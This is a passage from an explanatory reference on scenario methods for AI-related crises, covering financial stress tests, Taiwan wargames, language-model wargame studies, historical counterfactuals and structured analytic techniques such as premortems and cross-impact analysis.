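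System-wide exercises deal more directly with feedback between firms. The supervisor gives banks, insurers and funds the same scenario and asks each what it would do. It then checks whether their plans are compatible, for example whether there are enough buyers for the assets they plan to sell. If not, it can lower prices in the scenario and ask again. In a scenario with an AI slump, the exercise could reveal that several banks expect to sell data-centre loans to the same few investors.

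Such an exercise relies on firms knowing how they would behave. A human trader can explain a plan to a supervisor, but a firm may not know how its AI trading agent would react to a crash unlike any in its training data. The Bank of England's simulations could help by letting the Bank observe many agents in the same artificial market. Breeden suggests they could also be used to explore whether giving the agents different objectives would reduce herding. The results would depend on how closely the simulated agents resembled the ones firms use, which may change with every new model.

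## Wargames with human players and with language models

A system-wide exercise for banks relies on each firm's account of how it would react to a crash. The course of a war also depends on how people react to one another. In a wargame, people take the roles of commanders or political leaders and make their decisions. The organisers use a set of rules to work out the consequences, describe the new situation and ask for the next decision.

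The base case of a wargame gives every uncertain assumption its most likely value. An excursion case reruns the game with one or more of those assumptions changed. In a game about the border clash, the base case might give the commander four minutes to decide whether to strike. One excursion case could allow four hours, and another could require a second sensor to confirm the threat. If most players order the strike in the base case and few do in either excursion case, the short decision time and the missing confirmation probably both matter.

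### An invasion of Taiwan, played 24 times

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) reports 24 runs of a wargame by CSIS, a research organisation in Washington, in which China invades Taiwan in 2026. The game includes only capabilities that the countries have demonstrated or have concrete plans to field, and it is not a forecast about AI. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but they lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

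In the base case, Taiwan resists, the United States joins the war at once and Japan lets American aircraft fly from its bases. Cancian and colleagues ran it three times. China lost quickly in two runs, and the third ended in a stalemate that was going against China. The excursion cases then changed the assumptions in China's favour or against it. The average results were:

| | Base case | Changes that favour China | Changes that favour the defenders | Taiwan fights alone |
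|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese battalions ashore at the end | 30 | 43 | 22 | 165 |
| Share of Taiwan under Chinese control | 7% | 17% | 2% | All |
| Length of the fighting played | 14 days | 21 days | 7 days | 70 days |

One of the most important assumptions in the base case was that the JASSM-ER, a long-range American missile, had some ability to hit moving ships. The United States will have thousands of these missiles, but public sources do not make clear whether they can do this. Removing the ability slowed the destruction of the Chinese fleet but did not by itself give China a victory. Further changes, such as a late American entry into the war or a slow Taiwanese response, led to some stalemates that were trending in China's favor.

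China clearly won only two runs. In one, Taiwan fought alone. Cancian and colleagues designed the other, "Ragnarok", to find what would overturn their main result, much as a reverse stress test starts from a bank's losses and works back to their causes. China won that run when Japan stayed neutral and American bombers were also ineffective. Giving the United States better fighters and better-trained pilots made little difference, because about 90% of the aircraft the defenders lost were destroyed on the ground.

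Some assumptions mattered more in combination. When American players could not use the JASSM-ER against ships at sea, they could still fire it at Chinese ports and airfields. In runs where Washington also prohibited attacks on the Chinese mainland, they lost that option too.

Cancian and colleagues identified 25 uncertain assumptions. With two values each, these allow 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, combinations. Most excursion cases therefore changed several assumptions at once. This can reveal interactions that testing one assumption at a time would miss, but it makes it hard to tell which change caused a different result. For example, Japan was neutral in only one run, in which other assumptions also changed. The conclusion that Japanese bases are decisive rests more on geography than on that run, because fighters based in Guam could not fly enough missions over Taiwan.

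The published counts are also inconsistent. The list of runs contains 18 that favour China and one that favours the defenders, but the main text gives 19 and two, which would make 26 runs in all.

Every excursion case assumed that China would invade and that Taiwan would resist, and the game did not include nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Lights Out?* replaced the invasion with a blockade. After 26 games, CSIS concluded that a blockade would create escalation pressures that are hard to contain and could lead to a large war. Someone who had read only about the invasion game might have thought that China's prospects depended only on whether its troops could get ashore.

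### Assumptions inside the rules

A game's rules can hide assumptions that the players never discuss. In the CSIS game, a ship's defensive missile has a 70% chance of stopping an incoming one, and the ship fires two at each supersonic missile. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.3² = 91%

This calculation treats the two defensive missiles as independent. If jamming or a faulty radar meant that whenever one missed, the other did too, 30% of incoming missiles would get past this layer of defence instead of 9%.

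Historical data also suggest that the base case is too optimistic about ships' defences. After allowing for other defences and failures, 7.4% of supersonic missiles hit their targets in the game. In real attacks since 1967 on ships that were alert and defended themselves, 34 of 124 missiles hit, or 27%. Cancian and colleagues therefore included an excursion case in which 25% hit. The higher hit rate helped the defenders of Taiwan, because China had far more ships exposed.

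Peacetime tests can be a poor guide to combat. The US Air Force expected its AIM-9J air-to-air missile to hit 92% of the time, but it hit 13% of the time in Vietnam. A wargame could overstate an AI weapon's accuracy in the same way if its organisers take the figure from the developer's tests.

### Assumptions, players and chance

Two runs of a wargame can end differently for three reasons: the organisers changed an assumption, the players made different choices, or the dice fell differently. For a result Y, such as the number of aircraft lost, this can be written as

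Y = average + effect of the assumption + effect of the players + chance

In the runs that favoured China, American aircraft losses ranged from 90 to 774. Cancian and colleagues attribute most of this variation to the American players. Some rushed aircraft to bases near Taiwan and lost many of them, while others were more cautious. In another run, a Chinese player tried to defend China's coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the invasion fleet in one turn, so that run alone would have made an invasion look hopeless.

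Dice decided much of the fighting. When China fired a salvo of 25 supersonic missiles at a group of ships, the organisers rolled a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 6, no missile got through, and on a 20, the salvo destroyed the whole group.

Playing the same case several times with different people helps to separate these effects, but three runs reveal very little. Suppose that the defenders win two runs out of three, and let p be their true chance of winning each run. A 95% confidence interval contains the values of p that fit this result reasonably well. The lower end is the value at which two or more wins would happen only 2.5% of the time:

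3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 9%

The upper end is the value at which two or fewer wins would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 99%

Two wins in three runs are therefore consistent with anything from a probable defeat to a near-certain victory. Even three wins in three would be consistent with a true win rate as low as 29%. If the true rate is about two-thirds, the organisers would need about 85 runs to estimate it to within ten percentage points, and each run of the CSIS game took its players a day.

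Comparing two cases is no easier. Suppose the defenders win all three runs of the base case and lose all three runs of an excursion case that changes one assumption. This is the clearest difference that six runs can show. Yet if the assumption had no effect, three wins in six runs would still all fall in the base case by chance one time in 20.

Cancian and colleagues accept that their numbers are not statistical projections. They use the runs to understand how a war might unfold, which is what a small number of games is most useful for. Analysts who see an invasion fleet sink before its troops capture a port learn about a cause of the outcome that will probably matter in other runs too, but they don't learn how often the defenders would win.

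Players can also point out what the organisers missed. Participants suggested some of the assumptions that CSIS tested. This is an advantage of games with people over a computer model that varies only the inputs it already has.

### An AI weapon in the Taiwan Strait

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) used a wargame to study a crisis that directly involves AI. They also tested whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make the same choices as people. The published study had 107 national security experts in 21 teams.

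Each team advises the US president over two moves. In the first, many small Chinese militia boats surround an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The Americans have a new AI weapon that can choose targets and fire by itself. The team recommends when the ships may fire and how much the weapon may do without a human decision. In the second move, the president has used the weapon in fully automatic mode, regardless of the team's advice, and it has killed Chinese crew members by mistake. The team then recommends a response.

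The organisers varied three assumptions at random: whether the weapon was accurate, whether its crew was well trained, and whether China wanted to escalate after the accident or keep the status quo. That makes eight combinations, with fewer than three human teams for each. Lamparth and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, simulate whole teams of six players, with 80 games for each version of the instructions.

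China's attitude affected the choices of the human teams and of both models. The weapon's accuracy had a clear effect only on the models, although the human teams showed a tendency in the same direction.

The teams could choose from 21 actions over the two moves. For 13 of these actions, the study found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. For GPT-4, the number was eight. But with 21 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a gap of up to about 24 percentage points would not be statistically significant for an action that half the teams choose, so the models may have matched people less closely than these counts suggest.

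The differences were large enough to matter in a real crisis. GPT-3.5 was more willing than the experts to let the weapon fire automatically, while GPT-4 preferred to use it only for choosing targets. GPT-3.5 also recommended firing at the Chinese boats in 23 more games out of every 100 than GPT-4 did. A planner who used GPT-3.5 to represent American decision-makers would therefore reach different conclusions from one who used GPT-4.

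When Lamparth and colleagues later increased the human sample to 214 experts in 48 teams, the number of matching actions rose to 16 for GPT-3.5 and 10 for GPT-4. The weapon's accuracy no longer had a clear effect on either model, but crew training now affected GPT-3.5. Adding human players cannot directly explain these changes in how the models responded to their own instructions, so new model runs or a different analysis may be responsible.

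### How instructions changed the simulated teams

The models overreacted to some instructions and underreacted to others. In one test, Lamparth and colleagues compared games with and without the president's three priorities: protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5 recommended firing at the boats in 17 more games out of every 100, despite the instruction to avoid escalation. GPT-4 did not fire more often, but it became less likely to choose two of the options for holding fire.

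Asking the models to write out a discussion between the players before deciding also made their choices more aggressive. This brought them closer to the human teams in aggressiveness, but they also chose more actions in total, which moved them further from the human teams on that measure. Unlike real players, the simulated players made short statements and almost never disagreed, even when instructed to.

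Describing all the simulated players as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no statistically significant difference. This is a serious problem for using language models in place of people, because exploring differences between players is one of the main purposes of a wargame. A simulated game may vary less than one with human players because the same model plays every role.

Lamparth and colleagues classified 12 of the 14 options in the second move as aggressive, including defending, deterring and gathering intelligence. They acknowledge that this classification is subjective and use it only to compare groups, but a different classification could change how aggressive each group appears.

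The design also limits what the game can show about escalation. The president uses the weapon regardless of the team's advice, so every team faces the same accident. Only China's attitude afterwards varies, and the organisers assign it at random. The fixed accident makes the teams easier to compare, but even a team that advised holding fire could not prevent it. The game measures choices at two points in a crisis, without letting one side's choices provoke the other.

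### The Prompt War

Language models can play far more games than people can, so researchers can test every combination of a few assumptions. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) did this with five kinds of conflict: a preemptive war, a humanitarian intervention, a war over a sphere of influence, an attack on a separatist island and the defence of a partner. In each, he told OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that it led a nuclear-armed power and asked for a score from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

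He varied seven factors, each with two values, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations for each conflict and 640 cases in all. The model answered every case 100 times, for a total of 64,000 answers. The average score was 35. The factors changed it as follows:

| Change | Average effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Public support of 65% instead of 25% | +25.6 |
| Chance of victory at least 70% instead of at most 30% | +22.9 |
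| Universal instead of limited international condemnation | −8.9 |
| At least 10,000 military deaths instead of at most 1,000 | −7.6 |
| Economic loss of at least 5% of GDP instead of at most 2% | −6.5 |
| At least 10,000 civilian deaths instead of at most 5,000 | −5.7 |
| Opportunity closing soon instead of stable for a year | +1.1 |

The sizes of these effects depend on the values Chupilkin chose. Military deaths differ by a factor of at least ten between the two versions, but civilian deaths differ by a factor of only about two, so the table does not show that the model gives less weight to civilian deaths than to military deaths.

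Testing every combination also revealed interactions. When both public support and the chance of victory started low, raising support alone added 17.5 points and raising the chance of victory alone added 14.8. Raising both added about 48 points, 16 more than the sum of the separate effects. Someone who varied only one factor at a time from this starting point would have missed a third of the increase.

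The costs of war also mattered more when public support was high. Chupilkin contrasts this with the common view that human leaders worry less about casualties when the public is behind them. He also suggests a simpler explanation, that low support already pushes the score close to the bottom of the scale and leaves little room for other factors to lower it.

A high chance of victory raised the standard deviation of the model's 100 answers to a single case by 2.1 points, and strong public support for the war raised it by 1.8. Part of the increase may again be because the answers had more room to vary on the scale. Even so, a single answer from the model is least reliable in the cases where its answers most favour invasion. The defence of a partner was an exception, as it did not clearly increase the spread.

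### Model choice, time pressure and wording

Chupilkin repeated the war over a sphere of influence with four other models. The choice of model moved the average score more than any of the seven factors had:

| Model | Average score | Answers above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.6 | 4.4% |
| Claude Haiku 3.0 | 26.5 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 | 18.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.1 | 36.7% |

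He calls the factors that drive the decision remarkably consistent across models. Public support did raise the score in all five, but a higher chance of victory lowered Claude Sonnet 3.5's score by 7.7 points. Time pressure, in the form of a closing window of opportunity, raised that model's score by 19.3 points, more than any other factor did, but had no clear effect on GPT-4o-mini. A study that tested only one of these models could therefore reach a very different conclusion about time pressure depending on which one it chose.

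The wording of Chupilkin's question may also have affected the results. Every case ends by asking whether to invade "Country B". In the case about defending a partner, Country B is the partner asking for help, so the question is literally whether to invade an ally. This case had the highest average score of the five, at 43.4, presumably because the model took "invade" to mean approving the plan it had just read. A clearer question might have produced a different score, but repeating the same question 100 times cannot measure the difference.

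All of these models are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports sophisticated reasoning by newer frontier models in simulated nuclear crises, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) evaluates such models' tendencies in situations from escalation to arms control. Better reasoning might remove some of the odd results, such as the lower score when victory was likely, but the newer models' choices still would not measure what governments would do.

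### What thousands of runs can measure

Repeating a question many times reduces only the error due to chance. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their average over n runs is

s / √n

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the model's average is one point after 100 runs and 0.1 after 10,000. But suppose the model's average score is 30 and a real cabinet facing the same facts would score 60. After 10,000 runs, the analyst's estimate of the model's average is almost exact, but as a prediction of the cabinet's score it is still 30 points too low.

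The value of running a wargame with a language model depends on the model's role in the scenario. If a defence ministry plans to use a particular model as an adviser, the model is part of the system under test, and thousands of runs are a good way to find out when it recommends an attack. The ministry should use the same version and instructions as in real operations, since either can change the model's recommendations. It also has to study how commanders respond to the advice, which requires human players. If the model stands in for a foreign government, extra runs add little until someone has compared its choices with those of people who know that government well.

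Replacing people with computers has misled planners before. Lamparth and colleagues cite research on early American wargames, where play became more "rational" but nuclear use more frequent when computer models replaced human players.

Researchers can still combine the two kinds of game. For the border clash, they could run several language models through every combination of decision time, sensor confirmation and wording, then give human teams the few cases in which the models disagreed most or small changes reversed the decision. The language models would serve much the same purpose as Morris screening for a slow computer model, and the human teams would show whether the same assumptions matter to people.

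### From a war to its economic cost

A wargame usually ends with a military result, but a finance ministry also needs to know what the war would cost. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a study of how people might lose control of AI systems, estimates the cost of one conflict scenario at $5.5 trillion, or about 5% of annual world output. That figure is the midpoint of a range from $1 trillion to $10 trillion.

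The midpoint looks more precise than the range allows. It equals the expected cost if every value in the range is equally likely. But if the uncertainty is mainly about the order of magnitude, so that a cost between $1 trillion and $2 trillion is as likely as one between $4 trillion and $8 trillion, the expected cost is about $3.9 trillion and the median is √(1 × 10), or about $3.2 trillion.

A threshold value shows whether the difference matters. Suppose that a second set of sensors and a crisis hotline cost $20 billion a year and halve the yearly probability of war, p. They are worth the money if

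0.5 × p × cost of war > $20 billion

If the shock would cost $1 trillion, the safeguards are worth buying only if its yearly probability exceeds 4%. The threshold falls to about 0.7% at $5.5 trillion and 0.4% at $10 trillion. Across this range of costs, an official who puts the probability at 5% would buy the safeguards, and one who puts it at 0.1% would refuse them. For an official who puts it at 1%, the decision depends on the cost estimate.

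Part of the range from $1 trillion to $10 trillion could come from excursion cases. The CSIS runs lasted one to ten weeks on average, depending on the assumptions, and Cancian and colleagues warn that a real war might continue for months or years. Economists could estimate the damage to trade, factories and power supplies separately for a short war, a long stalemate and a blockade. A ministry could then see how much of the range comes from the type of war and how much from disagreement about the economic damage from the same war.

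## Historical counterfactuals and reviews of assumptions by analysts

Unlike the organisers of a wargame, historians cannot change one condition and replay events. To find out whether one past event caused another, they have to imagine what would have happened without it and defend their answer with evidence. Writers of AI scenarios rely on such arguments whenever they cite history. Some infer from the slow spread of electricity that companies will take decades to adopt AI, while others infer from the atomic bomb that the first state with very capable AI could dominate its rivals.

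### Tetlock and Belkin's criteria

In a 1996 book, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging a historical counterfactual. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, discusses each of them:

| Criterion | What the argument needs |
|---|---|
| Clarity | One stated change and one stated outcome |
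| Logical consistency | Linking principles that are compatible with one another and with the change |
| Historical consistency | A change that alters as few known facts as possible |
| Theoretical consistency | Links that agree with well-established theory |
| Statistical consistency | Links that agree with well-established statistical patterns |
| Projectability | Links that have testable implications for other cases |

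A dispute about American railroads illustrates logical consistency. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the US economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railroads, partly on the grounds that Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine earlier. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention that implies cars 50 years earlier should also imply railroads. Elster showed that this piece of support undermined Fogel's assumption of no railroads, but not that Fogel was wrong about growth.

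Virmajoki thinks such objections can go too far. We can ask what would have happened if a car had hit a wall at 40 km/h instead of 100 km/h without explaining why the driver would have slowed down.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. A forecaster writing an AI scenario might cite those four years as evidence that a state with far better AI than anyone else could force its rivals to obey.

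One test is to suppose that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who passed its designs to Moscow, had never joined the American bomb project. The claim is that the American nuclear monopoly would then have lasted longer and Washington could have used it to force Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe.

The claim does well on clarity and historical consistency. Removing one spy might lengthen the US nuclear monopoly by a year or two while changing little else. Bombing Soviet laboratories would also lengthen the monopoly, but would start a war, making it impossible to tell whether the monopoly or the war had caused a Soviet retreat.

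Logical consistency is a bigger problem. If being the only nuclear power were enough to force a retreat, it should have worked during the four years of American monopoly. Instead, the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. A defender could reply that the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and several hundred a few years later. But then the power comes from a large usable arsenal, not from the monopoly alone.

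The other criteria don't support the claim either. Strategists generally think it is easier to deter a rival from acting than to make it undo what it has done. There has been only one nuclear monopoly, so there are no statistics on how often monopolies work. The claim also implies that nuclear states should usually get their way against opponents without nuclear weapons, but the United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan.

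The remaining, narrower lesson is that a technical lead brings little power until the leader has enough usable weapons and is willing to use them. This probably applies to AI too. A very capable model in a data centre is not yet a military force, and rivals may copy or steal it before it becomes one.

The nuclear analogy is limited because AI can speed up AI research, while an atomic bomb could not help design the next one, so an AI lead might grow instead of shrinking as the nuclear lead did. Leaders might also be more willing to use AI that could disable a rival's missiles without killing anyone than a bomb that would kill huge numbers of civilians. The nuclear case is therefore good evidence against the idea that any lead in AI brings dominance, but weak evidence about a lead that widens quickly.

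### When one change leads to others

Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, warns that historians often change one fact and wrongly hold everything else constant. The political scientist John Mueller, for example, asked whether any events of the Cold War, including the Cuban missile crisis, would have ended differently without nuclear weapons. But without nuclear warheads, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would have had little reason to send missiles to Cuba, so the crisis might never have begun.

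Rivals also respond when a counterfactual changes what one state does. The historian Niall Ferguson suggested that Germany would have been more peaceful with a larger army before the First World War. Lebow replies that if France and Russia had each expanded their armies by half as much as Germany, Germany would have been back where it started. A scenario in which one state builds a commanding lead in AI while its rivals do nothing has the same flaw.

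Lebow considers many of the proposed criteria too strict. World politics has few established theories, and the most believable small changes, such as an illness or an undelivered message, are accidents that no political theory covers. Tetlock and Belkin, by contrast, worried that without agreed theories, each school of thought would invent counterfactuals to suit itself. In the monopoly example, the most useful checks were whether the argument contradicted itself and whether it worked in other cases, and neither needs an established theory.

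New evidence can sometimes test a counterfactual. After the Cuban missile crisis, former Kennedy administration officials maintained that Khrushchev would not have sent the missiles if Kennedy had seemed tougher. Lebow reports that later Soviet evidence suggested nearly the reverse, that Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and expected the US Navy to stop an open shipment. Such tests would be more convincing if scholars wrote down their predictions before seeing the documents, but few do, according to *Predicting The Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2026).

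### Measuring how much a past event matters to a forecast

Researchers can measure how much a different past would change people's forecasts, even without knowing what would have happened. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, tried this with US-China relations. They interviewed 15 experts, read the work of many more and sorted their views into four schools by how aggressive and how capable each school thought China was.

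They then estimated the probability that each school would give to each of five futures, including one in which China "lashes out militarily" within ten years. This produced 20 forecasts, and repeating them for four different pasts produced another 80.

Few of the forecasts changed much. The school most worried about China lowered its estimate of the chance of military action from 39% to 32% in a world where Washington had pressed Taiwan harder to prepare its defences. In a world without the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the estimated chance of an attempt to seize Taiwan fell by only three percentage points.

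Scoblic and colleagues call this a pilot. They estimated all the probabilities themselves from what experts had said and written, so the small changes may partly reflect their own views. Even with better data, the method would measure what experts believe about causes, not the causes. Forecasters could use it to check whether a disputed event in AI policy matters to anyone's forecast of war. For example, people arguing about chip exports may be focusing on the wrong event if the outcome would barely change either side's forecast.

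### Reviewing the assumptions in a written scenario

Intelligence agencies and military planners use several structured techniques to review written judgments. In a key assumptions check, analysts write down a conclusion and list everything that must be true for it to hold, including what the author took for granted. They ask why they believe each assumption, what could make it false and whether the conclusion would still hold without it. In Citrini's memo, such a check would expose the assumption that the government would not respond, which Citadel questioned.

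"What if" analysis starts from an event that most people think unlikely. Analysts suppose that it has happened, work backwards through the steps that could have led to it, and list signs that would show those steps were under way.

A premortem applies similar reasoning to a plan. Collins's *The premortem* summarises the version that the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down possible reasons alone, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. The team then shares the reasons one at a time and changes the plan. In a premortem for air-campaign planning software, a previously silent team member pointed out that the algorithms would run too slowly on laptops in the field.

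James Dewar and colleagues developed assumption-based planning at RAND for the US Army. Planners using the method look for assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan would need major changes if they failed, and vulnerable, meaning they could plausibly fail within the planning period. For each one, planners choose a warning sign, a shaping action that makes the assumption more likely to hold, and a hedge in case it fails.

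The border clash from the start of this reference can serve as an example. Suppose that a defence ministry plans to let software recommend targets as long as a commander approves each strike. The plan has at least three load-bearing assumptions:

| Assumption | Warning sign | Shaping action | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commander can judge the advice in four minutes | Commanders approve deliberately false recommendations in exercises | Train commanders with faulty advice | Hold fire unless a second sensor confirms the threat |
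| The software can distinguish a troop rotation from an attack | False alarms increase when the rival changes its routine | Agree with the rival to announce large troop movements | Have analysts assess the threat without seeing the software's answer |
| The rival will regard a strike on one battery as limited | The rival moves nuclear launchers close to ordinary air defences | Agree to keep launchers away from the border | Remove batteries that protect launchers from the target list |

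The last assumption could fail even if the software worked perfectly. If the troops really were preparing to attack, a strike on the battery would still expose the rival's launchers and might lead to nuclear war. A ministry that spent its whole budget on better software would not remove this danger.

Warning signs are useful only if they appear early enough for the hedge to work. Exercises could show months in advance that commanders approve false recommendations, but a false alarm during the clash leaves only four minutes to respond. The method also can't help with an assumption that nobody lists. Robust decision making reduces this problem, but only for assumptions inside a computer model.

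### Cross-impact balance analysis

A review that takes assumptions one at a time can miss contradictions between them. Cross-impact balance analysis scores how strongly each development promotes or hinders the others, and keeps only combinations in which every development is consistent with the rest.

Here is a small example with invented scores. Two nuclear rivals can have high or low tension, automatic or human-controlled weapons, and a closed or open hotline. Positive scores promote the outcome at the top of the column, and negative scores promote its opposite equally strongly:

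| | High tension | Automatic weapons | Closed hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| High tension | – | +2 | +1 |
| Low tension | – | −1 | −2 |
| Automatic weapons | +2 | – | 0 |
| Human-controlled weapons | −1 | – | 0 |
| Closed hotline | +1 | 0 | – |
| Open hotline | −2 | 0 | – |

For each possible state l of a factor j, the analyst adds up the scores from all the other factors in scenario z:

θⱼ,ₗ(z) = Σ C(i → j), summed over every other factor i

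A scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state with the highest total, with ties allowed. High tension (2 + 1 = +3), automatic weapons (+2) and a closed hotline (+1) form a consistent scenario, as do low tension, human-controlled weapons and an open hotline. The other six combinations are inconsistent. For example, high tension is inconsistent with human-controlled weapons because it promotes automatic ones.

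Changing one score can remove a scenario. Suppose that high tension makes leaders keep the hotline open, so its effect on closing the line is −1 instead of +1. The original dangerous scenario is then no longer consistent. High tension and automatic weapons can now occur together in a consistent scenario only if the hotline is open, and only because the scores for and against high tension tie at 2 − 2 = 0. If the effect of automatic weapons on tension then falls from +2 to +1.5, only the peaceful scenario is left. The dangerous scenario therefore depends heavily on whether a crisis closes or opens communication.

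### A simulated panel of experts

Real applications need hundreds of scores, and collecting them from experts takes a long time. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had a language model produce the scores instead. They studied Germany's energy transition to 2050, not an AI shock.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview simulated a panel of five experts in fields from energy policy to public behaviour. The panel chose 15 factors with three states each, which allow about 14 million combinations. It scored their influence on one another from −3 to +3, agreeing on every score after debate, and rated its confidence in each score.

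Ross and Ross then ran 10,000 simulations in five-year steps. In each run, they drew the scores at random around the panel's values, with a wider spread where the panel was less confident. They also added two kinds of shock. Structural shocks changed the scores themselves, to test whether a scenario held up if the panel had misjudged the causes. Dynamic shocks changed the totals while a scenario was developing and partly carried over from one period to the next, as a long disruption might.

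By 2050, more of the simulated pathways had reached emissions close to Germany's net-zero goal. Ross and Ross define a scenario's robustness as the share of runs in which it stays consistent after the scores change. Their paper demonstrates this test but does not report the shares. A second simulated panel then chose one pathway, but it was told to prefer those that reached net zero, so its choice is not evidence that net zero is likely.

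Using one model for every expert also weakens the test, because it can make their errors correlated. If each expert's error on a score has a standard deviation of one point and the errors are independent, the error of the average of five experts has a standard deviation of √(1/5), or about 0.45 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation is √((1 + 4 × 0.8)/5), or about 0.92 points, only 8% lower than with one expert.

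The shocks would rarely correct a shared error, because the panel also chose their size. The structural shocks were typically 0.3 points, and the panel's most confident scores varied by only another 0.2. If the model was confidently wrong by two points, hardly any of the 10,000 runs would include the right value. Ross and Ross suggest using different AI models as the experts. That might help, but models trained on similar data could still share errors, so a few human experts should check the scores that matter most.

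Ross and Ross also acknowledge that a consistent scenario can still make a poor story, and that their method does not model sudden breaks in how a system works. This is a serious limit for AI shocks, because a method that looks for stable combinations may never produce a sudden break such as a bank run or a nuclear strike.

### Scenario exercises can raise every probability

These techniques all make analysts consider more possibilities, but that doesn't always make their judgments more accurate. Tetlock tested this in his long study of political forecasters. He asked experts about the Japanese economy and about the future of Canada around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. The experts first gave probabilities for a few broad outcomes, then for many detailed scenarios leading to those outcomes.

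The probabilities of all the outcomes should add up to 100%. Collins reports that in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, experts' probabilities for Canada did at first, but their total averaged 158% after the exercise. It reached 209% among "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who combine many ideas and change their minds readily. "Hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything, were less affected. Foxes had forecast better in the rest of the study, but the foxes who specialised in the topic were the most misled (Econlib, 2006).

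Rescaling the answers to total 100% doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose an expert gives a country a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of staying together. After imagining several routes to a break-up, the expert gives those routes a combined 78% chance but leaves the chance of staying together at 80%. The total is 158%, so rescaling puts the chance of a break-up at 49%, more than double the original estimate. In Tetlock's study, the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level even after rescaling.

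Canada did not break up, so any exercise that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to reduce accuracy. The same exercise might have helped before a surprise that did happen, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union. But the totals above 100% are an error whatever happens.

### Experiments on the premortem

Most premortem experiments measure how many problems people find or how confident they feel. Collins calls the literature thin. In a 1989 experiment, participants who imagined that an event had already happened produced about 30% more reasons for it, but nobody assessed whether the reasons were good. Klein's 2007 article wrongly cites the experiment as showing that imagining this helps people identify reasons for future outcomes correctly 30% more often.

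In a 2010 experiment, 178 students evaluated a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed, reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, had 53 students evaluate a university's response to a security breach. Confidence fell more among students who did a premortem than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups did no better or worse than individuals. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident, and neither study tested the plans in practice.

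The best evidence for premortems comes from a 2016 study of 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Working in teams of four to six, they had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. Senior faculty members scored the answers without knowing which technique each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did, and were better at finding the surprises that had occurred in the real project. This is encouraging, but the study covered only about 20 teams and one engineering problem. *Improving Planning* (Peabody, 2017) tested the method in the field with 52 army cadets, whose teams planned and carried out six short exercises. Researchers cannot test premortems on plans for an AI-driven war in this way, because they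 cannot carry out the plans.

### Experiments on competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses is meant to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their first idea. Analysts list the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, mark whether each item fits each explanation, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. In the border clash, the explanations might be a troop rotation and preparation for an attack. Fuel trucks near the border fit both explanations, so they do little to help analysts choose between them.

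Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who had just learned the analysis of competing hypotheses with analysts from the same cohort who had not. The 50 analysts were randomly assigned to the two groups, and those who used the technique gave less coherent probabilities and were slightly less accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined how the same analysts had handled the evidence. Those who used the technique were less likely to take account of base rates, meaning how common each explanation was to begin with.

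Neglecting base rates could be disastrous in a crisis. Suppose that only one troop movement in a thousand is preparation for an attack, and that the new evidence is three times as likely before an attack as during a rotation. The chance of an attack is then

(0.001 × 3) / (0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × 1) ≈ 0.3%

A rotation is still over 300 times as likely as an attack, but an analyst who considered only the evidence in the table might conclude that an attack was the better explanation.

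Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) add in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* that judging evidence one item at a time discourages analysts from noticing that several items may have the same cause. For example, if fuel trucks and new tents are both signs of the same troop movement, counting them separately exaggerates the evidence.

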